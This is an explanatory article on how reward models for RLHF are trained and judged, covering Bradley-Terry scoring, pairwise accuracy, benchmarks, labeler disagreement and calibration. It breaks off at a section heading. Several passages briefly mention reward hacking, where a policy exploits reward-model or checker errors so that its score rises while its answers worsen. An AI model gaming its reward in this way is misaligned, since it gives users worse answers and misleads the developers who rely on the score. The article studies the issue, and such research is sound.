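# Pairwise accuracy and calibration of reward models, and whether an imperfect reward model is good enough

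## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer to it and returns a single number, higher for a better answer. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't particularly incline it to write the answer a user would want, and nobody knows how to express that goal as a formula. Developers therefore collect human judgements of answers, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgements during the rest of training, which lets them score millions of answers instead of the thousands that people can judge.

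The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Two OpenAI projects did much to establish it for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. Summaries from a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries were preferred 43 percent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to many kinds of instructions. Its labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

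### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released about 65,000 of these choices. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by asking labelers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

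Some labelers use a finer scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the extra detail and keep a binary label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team proposed using the strength of the preference in training, and that the Llama 3 team dropped this when the benefit shrank. The label is also only relative, since the labeler picks an answer even when both are wrong.

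To build the reward model itself, developers usually start from a language model that has already had some fine-tuning. They take off the last layer, which produces the probabilities of the next word, and put in its place a small layer that produces one number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The difference, Δ = r(A) − r(B), is the score margin. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the margin into a probability:

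P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

| Score margin Δ | Probability that a person prefers A | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the curve from a simple account of how people choose. Suppose a person perceives the quality of each answer with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (roughly bell-shaped, with a longer tail on one side), the person picks A with exactly the probability above. The size of the random errors in human judgement therefore sets the unit of the score.

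The formula also assumes that all answers to a prompt can be scored on a single scale from worse to better. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, which implies that 88 percent of people prefer A to C. The preferences of groups with mixed tastes don't always fit this pattern. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems fair.

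Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with Δ now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the training loss is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. A margin of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, a margin of 0 costs 0.69, and a margin of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The steepness of the loss equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. A pair that the model gets right by a margin of 2 therefore receives a push of 0.12, and a pair that it gets wrong by the same margin receives a push of 0.88. Confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

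This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the margin unchanged, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73 percent, and so do scores of 103 and 102. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers compare only answers to the same prompt. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and 2 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the tax answer was better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that differences in reward predict preferences, but the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their labelers.

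### Pairwise accuracy

The usual test of a reward model takes pairs that it did not see in training and counts. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Five invented pairs are enough to show the calculation:

| Pair | Score of preferred answer | Score of other answer | Margin | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | yes |
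| 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.0 | no |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | yes |

Four of the five margins are positive, so the accuracy is 80 percent. Guessing would average 50 percent here, but it scores lower on some benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing would average 25 percent on those questions.

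Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so pair 3, which the model barely got right, counts as much as pair 1. Doubling every score in the table doubles each margin but changes no signs, so the accuracy stays at 80 percent. But the model's probability for the preferred answer rises from 88 to 98 percent in pair 1 and falls from 27 to 12 percent in pair 4, and the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different confidence. A separate measure, calibration, shows whether the confidence is justified.

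### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them would make no difference. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which spend extra computation on each query. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

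Policy gradient methods go further and change the policy directly, making answers with above-average reward more likely. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts an average from each score. What remains is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become a little more likely and answers with a negative advantage a little less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
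5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the round starts again.

Each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction of the average of advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt). Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ∇ log π(answer | prompt) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest.

The common versions differ mainly in the third step. RLOO compares each score with the average of the other answers' scores. Scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give advantages of about +0.37, −0.17, +0.10 and −0.30, so all four answers contribute to the update, whereas best-of-N would discard three of them. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO, the method in both OpenAI projects, trains an extra network to predict the score that the policy should expect, and also limits how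 far one update can move the policy. In RLOO and GRPO, the subtraction cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt, which is useful because the constant is arbitrary.

Left to itself, this loop would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Stiennon and colleagues replaced the plain score with

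total reward = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

where π_start is the policy before this stage of training and β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β = 0.05, a value that Malik and colleagues used in their PPO runs, the charge comes to about 0.12. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores have some basis.

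The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β). If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 485 million when β is 0.05. Training only approximates this optimum, as Zeng and colleagues say, but when β is small, a modest difference in score is enough to outweigh the penalty.

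### Judges and checkers

Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, giving it the question, two answers and instructions for choosing between them. One widely used prompt also tells the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence its choice. Researchers call such judges generative reward models and test them on the same benchmarks as scalar reward models, which output a single score. On the 2025 leaderboard of *RewardBench 2*, a scalar model with eight billion parameters came first, narrowly ahead of the best judge.

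In mathematics and code, a plain program can often provide the reward instead of a learned model, by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the software's tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable this way whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, needs almost no compute, and gives the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned model does. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics the checker can go wrong, because a correct answer can be written in many equivalent ways, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions. That paper treats rule-based checks as proxy rewards, just like trained reward models and judges.

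Current systems mix all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains an open model with rule-based checkers for logic and code and model-based verifiers for science questions. For tasks with no checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference, and the result is converted into a Bradley-Terry win rate that serves as the reward.

### The gold reward

Researchers should ask people whether a policy has really improved, but collecting human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of people, because measuring small differences at many points along many training runs would have taken an enormous number of human labels. This model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the work of Ouyang and colleagues, supplied the gold reward, which the experiment treats as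 true. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against these imperfect approximations of the gold model and measured the gold reward throughout.

The method makes measurement inexpensive but less realistic. In every pair, the answer with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred, so the copies learned from labels without the disagreement that people show. The gold model also makes errors, and a policy that earns a high gold reward may still write answers that people dislike. Such an experiment measures how well one model can substitute for another, and its results apply to human preferences only to the extent that substituting for a model resembles substituting for human judgment.

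Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold reward to check against. They have only the reward model's score, which approximates the preferences of some paid labelers, who in turn represent everyone who will use the language model. The score typically agrees with people on 70 to 80 percent of pairs of answers, and if a policy trains against it for too long, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. The question is therefore how good an approximation the score needs to be.

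## What 70 to 80 percent agreement with people means

A reward model that picks the preferred answer 75 percent of the time gets one pair in four wrong, and people disagree with each other about as often. How much of the error is due to the model depends on how often labelers agree and on which pairs the test contains.

### Where the figure comes from

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers on a shared set of summaries, answered their questions in a chat room and fired the lowest performers. Two labelers who judged the same pair of Reddit summaries still chose the same one only 72 percent of the time, where coin flips would agree 50 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. On summaries of news articles, which their reward model had not trained on, the version with 6.7 billion parameters matched the labeler's choice in 66.5 percent of pairs,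 almost as often as two labelers matched each other (66.9 percent).

Accuracy rose slowly with more data and larger models. Each doubling of the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. If the trend held, gaining ten points from data alone would take about nine doublings, or about 500 times as many comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues got similar numbers on a much wider range of instructions. Their labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. To test whether reward models generalize to new people, they split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy was about three points lower, at 69.6 percent, for the group left out.

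For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with others. Anthropic researchers later labeled some of the same pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, although Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite it as agreement between annotators. Two crowdworkers may well have agreed with each other more often.

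Meta's Llama 2 team collected more than a million comparisons in 2023 and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which scored 63.2 and 64.5 percent respectively on Meta's own test pairs. The helpfulness model scored 75.5 percent on OpenAI's summary comparisons and 80.0 percent on a Stanford collection of preferences. Its score varied more between tests than most reward models' scores differed on a single test.

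Reward models have improved a good deal since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that picks the answer preferred by visitors to a public chatbot site 79.8 percent of the time. In a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, most models score between 57 and 68 percent on the same votes. The best scores on tests with checked right answers range from about 86 to 98 percent, depending on the test, but 70 to 80 percent is still a good result on tests of what people prefer.

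### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If labelers disagree, no reward model can match all of their choices. Their agreement rate limits the accuracy of even the best possible predictor, and a short calculation gives that limit.

For a given pair of answers, let q be the share of labelers who prefer the more popular one, so q is at least 0.5. Two randomly drawn labelers agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². The best possible predictor always picks the popular answer, so it matches a randomly drawn labeler with probability q.

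Now write m = 2q − 1 for the size of the majority. It is 0 when labelers split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Averaged over all the pairs in a test, the two quantities become

agreement rate A = (1 + average of m²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of m) / 2

Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the best possible accuracy is at least A. In the other direction, the average of a set of numbers can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares. The average of m² is 2A − 1, so the average of m is at most √(2A − 1). Together:

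A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two labelers agree 73 percent of the time, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is between 73 and 84 percent, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose labelers are unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect predictor matches a given labeler on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, for an accuracy of 73 percent. If labelers instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, two labelers still agree about 73 percent of the time, but a predictor that always picks the majority choice is right 84 percent of the time.

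Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, so the ceiling moves a long way within one project:

| Agreement between two people | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

Another of their measurements helps to narrow the range. When they replaced a single label with the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. If labelers had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would not have risen, because a majority vote on an evenly split pair is as random as a single label. If labelers had split in the same proportion on every pair, and the researchers had judged as one more labeler would, agreement would have risen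 to about 78 percent. The observed 77 percent is close to this second case, which suggests a ceiling a little above 80 percent for their data. This estimate is rough because their agreement rates have error margins of two to four points.

A reward model that matches the rate at which labelers agree with each other may still have room to improve. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, at 72.4 percent, predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would have. A better predictor is possible because a second labeler makes mistakes of her own, while a model trained on thousands of choices can average such mistakes out. Bai and colleagues saw a hint of this on about 320 comparisons, where their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers.

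The ceiling also applies only when the test uses single labels. If every pair splits labelers 84 to 16, the majority of three labelers picks the more popular answer 93 percent of the time, so a perfect predictor would match the majority that often. Two projects that report the same accuracy may therefore have used very different tests.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Another way to read the 75 percent is to suppose that each pair has a right answer and that some labels are simply wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels and a the reward model's true accuracy. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

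observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

and solving for a gives

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, the label error rate is 16 percent. With 75 percent observed agreement, the formula gives a true accuracy of (0.75 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 87 percent. The reward model would then be wrong on roughly one pair in eight, and the other apparent errors would come from wrong labels.

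The result is sensitive to e, which developers rarely know well:

| Share of wrong labels | Implied agreement between two labelers | True accuracy if 75% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 78% |
| 10% | 82% | 81% |
| 16% | 73% | 87% |
| 20% | 68% | 92% |

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Close pairs are hard for labelers and reward models alike, so their errors tend to fall on the same pairs. An invented test set, half of it easy pairs and half close ones, shows the effect:

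| Pairs | Wrong labels | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 97% | 95% |
| Close half | 30% | 62% | 55% |
| All pairs | 16% | just under 80% | 75% |

Applying the formula to only the bottom row's error rate and observed accuracy gives 87 percent, but the real figure is just under 80. The average doesn't show that the reward model does little better than guessing on the close half.

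Reward models can also repeat labelers' mistakes, because they learn from the labels. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. People preferred it 84.1 percent of the time and the reward model 82.8 percent. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 76.4 percent for people and 62.6 percent for the reward model. Both favored longer text, but the reward model did so more strongly. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A reward model that learns this preference is marked correct for it in any test against the same crowdworkers' labels.

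Both problems make the corrected figure too high, so 87 percent is best read as an upper estimate of the reward model's true accuracy.

### How the choice of pairs moves the figure

The Llama 2 team asked labelers how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, which makes it possible to split the accuracy by how different the two answers were. Each reward model here faces the test pairs from its own domain:

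| Labeler's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The same reward model could therefore score anywhere from 55 to 94 percent on safety, depending on which pairs were selected. People also agreed with each other more on the distinct pairs. The team argued that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy. That seems right for single mistakes, since picking the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm.

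Many projects make their tests easier by leaving out close pairs. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest available strength of preference. When Stiennon and colleagues compared candidate reward models, they kept only labels above a confidence threshold, set for each labeler so that the remaining labels would agree with the researchers 80 percent of the time. Both choices are sensible, but they raise the reported accuracy, so any difference from Llama 2's 63 percent may reflect the test sets as much as the reward models.

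Reward model accuracy fell when Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. Two good answers usually have similar scores, and telling them apart may take more skill. Training data also contains fewer excellent answers. An old test set is therefore likely to overstate a reward model's accuracy once the policy has improved.

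The effect is plain in PPE, a test set described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its human-preference part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. That part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages. The answers come from 20 popular models, chosen partly because they had already gone through some form of RLHF and would be hard to tell apart. Votes for a tie don't count toward accuracy.

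In October 2024 a panel of language-model judges had the highest accuracy on these votes, at 68.6 percent, and the best scalar reward model scored 66.6 percent. Less than a year later, the model from Liu and colleagues reached 79.8 percent, so the earlier scores were not the ceiling, even though each label is a single vote by a stranger.

The formula for the ceiling, used in reverse, shows that if a predictor can match 79.8 percent of single votes, two visitors who judge the same pair must agree at least 68 percent of the time. This assumes that no test votes leaked into the training data. Frick and colleagues call leakage a very real risk for any public benchmark, and Liu and colleagues gathered their training pairs from more than 40 public sources.

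### Benchmarks with checked answers

Several benchmarks avoid human disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is demonstrably better, so a perfect reward model could score close to 100 percent on them.

RewardBench, released by Lambert and other researchers in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories, which are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to Frick and colleagues, its makers took many of the chat pairs from existing tests of language models and checked the labels by hand. Each coding pair contains a correct program and a buggy one. The safety pairs test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate and a real answer when it isn't. The hard chat pairs include answers designed to mislead a judge.

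The benchmark is now too easy to separate good reward models. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 percent brought no consistent gain on seven newer measures. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had trained on very similar data. (Whether any benchmark predicts the quality of the policy that results from training is a separate question.)

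RM-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a reward model responds to substance or to style. Each pair contains a correct answer and one with a subtle error, and both come in plainer and more elaborate versions. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9 percent on the easy pairs, 71.9 percent on the normal ones and 42.1 percent on the hard ones, where random guessing would score about 50 percent. Their own best model scored 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5 percent, so reward models don't have to rely heavily on style.

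One objection to such benchmarks is that the wrong answers are often artificial. If someone makes the worse answer by damaging a good one, its errors may differ from those a policy makes during training. The other half of PPE instead takes its wrong answers from a language model's own attempts. It draws 32 answers to each prompt from one model and grades them with existing tests in mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and with programs that check whether an answer followed the instructions.

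*RewardBench 2* goes furthest in varying how it decides what is correct. Malik and colleagues wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished prompts from real users, and built each of the six domains differently:

- Factuality has 475 prompts. Two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept only answers on which both gave the same verdict.
- Precise instruction following has 160. Each prompt carries an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks whether the answer meets it.
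- Mathematics has 183. The researchers used majority voting among answers to find candidates and then checked every item by hand.
- Safety has 450, with written criteria for when a model should comply, and a manual check of every example.
- Focus has 495. To get off-topic answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompt slightly and collected answers to the altered version.
- Ties has 102 questions with several equally correct answers, and uses its own scoring.

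The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. This weighting matters because reward models do worst on instruction following. The leading model in the paper averaged 84.1 percent overall, with 98.4 percent on focus and 66.3 percent on precise instruction following.

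A score on this benchmark also differs from pairwise accuracy because, outside the Ties domain, the reward model must rank the one correct answer above all three wrong ones. Suppose it ranks the correct answer above any single wrong answer with probability p. If the three comparisons were independent, it would get all of them right with probability p³. If they always had the same outcome, the probability would be p. When the wrong answers' scores are independent of one another, the probability lies between p³ and p, because all three comparisons share the correct answer's score. For example, a model that guesses at random has a p of 50 percent, which makes p³ 12.5 percent, but it picks the correct answer out of four 25 percent of the time.

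A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent could therefore score anywhere from 42 to 75 percent on such questions. Conversely, a score of 84 percent implies a pairwise accuracy between 84 and 94 percent. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 points lower on the second RewardBench than on the first. The drop comes partly from harder prompts and partly from this change in scoring.

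The table shows the scores that Liu and colleagues published in July 2025 for two reward models on all of these tests. The first is INF-ORM, an open 70-billion-parameter model that was among the best of the previous generation. The second is the strongest version of their own eight-billion-parameter model.

| Test | What decides the right answer | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
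| RewardBench | Hand-checked or constructed pairs | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, with style varied | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic grading | 64.4% | 87.2% |
| *RewardBench 2* | Best of four, checked in several ways | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| PPE, human preference | One visitor's vote | 64.2% | 79.8% |

The models score almost the same in the first row but are 20 points apart on RM-Bench. The newer model scores lowest on human votes, the only row in which the people who supplied the labels were free to disagree. An accuracy of 80 percent could therefore be excellent on one test and mediocre on another.

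### Mistakes and differences of taste

Labelers disagree for two different reasons. One of them may have missed a factual error or clicked too quickly, and a second look would resolve the disagreement. Or both may have read carefully but want different things, such as a short answer and a thorough one. Both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement rate in the same way, but the noise correction makes sense only for the first.

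There is good evidence that mistakes account for a large part of the disagreement. When the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose from between 65 and 80 percent to about 95 percent. Some may have deferred to a confident colleague, but a rise of that size is hard to explain if most of the disagreement was about taste.

Liu and colleagues gave labelers more help. They retrained a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 on data that people had checked in different ways. When the labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had a guideline for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants, it rose by 3.2 points. The team also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in about 14 million pairs that its checks had rejected, then added those pairs to the training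 data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were reversed. Language models had written a large share of such public labels, though, so the result does not reflect human carelessness alone.

The mistakes seem to come more from hard comparisons than from a few careless labelers. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labelers who agreed least with the others, the reward model did not become more accurate. They also found that keeping labels given with low confidence worked better than discarding them.

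Taste matters as well, and datasets in which several people judged the same item show where. Wang and colleagues examined two of them. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of answers, 45.6 percent of pairs had at least one person on each side. That sounds like more disagreement than the earlier figures, but it mostly reflects the number of judges. If every pair split people 84 to 16, four judges would be unanimous only about half the time. More telling is that the disagreement depended on the question. People gave fully consistent judgements of harmlessness on 87.1 percent of the pairs, whereas 42.8 percent of the pairs drew opposite judgements of helpfulness. Careless clicking should affect both questions about equally. (Part of the consistency may have a duller explanation, since most answers to ordinary prompts are harmless and there is nothing to disagree about.)

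In the other dataset, HelpSteer2, people rated single answers from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by two points or more on 43.5 percent of the answers for helpfulness and on 42.0 percent for correctness, where taste ought to matter little. Either people made many factual mistakes or they disagreed about how severely to mark an error, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Some disagreement comes from the instructions labelers were given. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a request for help robbing a bank is also the most harmful. The two groups of labelers had judged by different standards, and neither had made a mistake, but a single score has to combine both standards.

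Correcting for label noise gives a misleading result when people disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a concise answer, 40 percent prefer a detailed one, and both groups know what they like. A reward model that always scores the concise answer higher matches 60 percent of the labels, the most that any single ranking can match. With 60 percent observed accuracy and a 40 percent error rate, the formula gives a true accuracy of 100 percent, because it treats everyone who prefers the detailed answer as mistaken.

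Collecting more labels per pair would make it clearer which answer is more popular, but it wouldn't help that 40 percent. To serve them, a reward model has to account for whose preference it is predicting. Current models aren't very good at this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can pick the answer that suits a particular user, and even the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76 percent in all three subject areas. Larger models didn't always do better. In one family, the seven-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter one in every area. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly measure correctness or general usefulness, not whether a reward model captures what different users want. A reward model could score 97 percent on RewardBench and still predict the majority's preference for every user.

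## What calibration measures that accuracy does not

The margin between two answers' reward scores predicts what share of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A margin of 2, for example, predicts about 88 percent. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it is the same whether the predicted percentages are close to the real ones or far off.

To test calibration, a researcher gathers the pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 percent chance of being preferred, then counts how often people preferred it. The model is calibrated if they did so about 88 percent of the time and its predictions at every other level also match people's choices.

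To state this exactly, let c be the model's confidence in a pair, meaning the probability it gives to the answer that it scores higher. For a margin of size |Δ|, c = 1 / (1 + e^(−|Δ|)), which is never below 50 percent. The model is calibrated if, for every value of c,

P(people prefer the higher-scoring answer, given confidence c) = c

### Diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Few test sets contain many pairs at exactly 88 percent confidence, so researchers sort the pairs into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram shows each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal, such as one at 90 percent confidence and 75 percent accuracy, means the model is overconfident in that bin, and a point above it means the model is underconfident.

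Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. The number depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and overconfident and underconfident pairs in the same bin cancel out. Small test sets also inflate it. With ten bins of 100 pairs each, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

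The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the model picked the preferred answer and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Take a group of pairs with confidence c and accuracy a. Their average Brier score is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

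The second term is a penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when c equals a. The first term remains even in a calibrated model, and it shrinks as accuracy in the group approaches 100 percent. The Brier score therefore improves when a model separates easy pairs from hard ones, as well as when its probabilities are better calibrated.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three reward models each pick the preferred answer on 75 percent of pairs. Model A has 75 percent confidence on every pair. Model B ranks every pair as A does but doubles the margin from 1.1 to 2.2, which raises its confidence to 90 percent. Model C has 95 percent confidence on half the pairs and 55 percent on the other half, and its accuracy matches its confidence in each half. The last row adds a model that has 50 percent confidence on every pair and picks an answer by coin flip.

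| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on all pairs | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| B | 90% on all pairs | 75% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| C | 95% on half, 55% on half | 75% | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.44 |
| Coin | 50% on all pairs | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A, B and C have the same accuracy. B has a higher ECE because its confidence is 15 points too high, but A, C and the coin all have an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones.

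C has the best Brier score and training loss. A developer who uses C can tell which half of its verdicts to trust, but with A she can't tell where the mistakes are. If she paid people to check C's uncertain half, the remaining verdicts would be 95 percent accurate. With A, she could only pick pairs to check at random, and the remaining verdicts would still be 75 percent accurate.

Calibration does tie confidence to accuracy in one respect. If a model is right on a share c of the pairs with confidence c, then averaging over all pairs gives

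accuracy = average confidence

C's average confidence, for instance, is (95 + 55) / 2 = 75 percent. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a quick test for overconfidence. If a model's average confidence is higher than its accuracy, it must be overconfident somewhere, and its ECE is at least as large as the difference. But a model can pass this test and still be poorly calibrated. A model with C's confidence levels that was right on 75 percent of the pairs in both halves would pass, but its ECE would be 0.20.

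The Brier score also has a neater relation to human disagreement than accuracy does. The agreement rate alone gives only a range for the best possible accuracy, but it fixes the best possible Brier score exactly. A perfect forecaster gives each pair the true share q of people who prefer the more popular answer, which leaves an average Brier score of q(1 − q). Two labelers disagree on that pair with probability 2q(1 − q), exactly twice as much. Hence

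best possible Brier score = (1 − agreement rate) / 2

At 73 percent agreement, this limit is 0.135. Model C, at 0.1475, would be close to it, and model A, at 0.1875, would have considerable room to improve. Accuracy alone would not show whether either model could improve.

### Why each pair must enter in both orders

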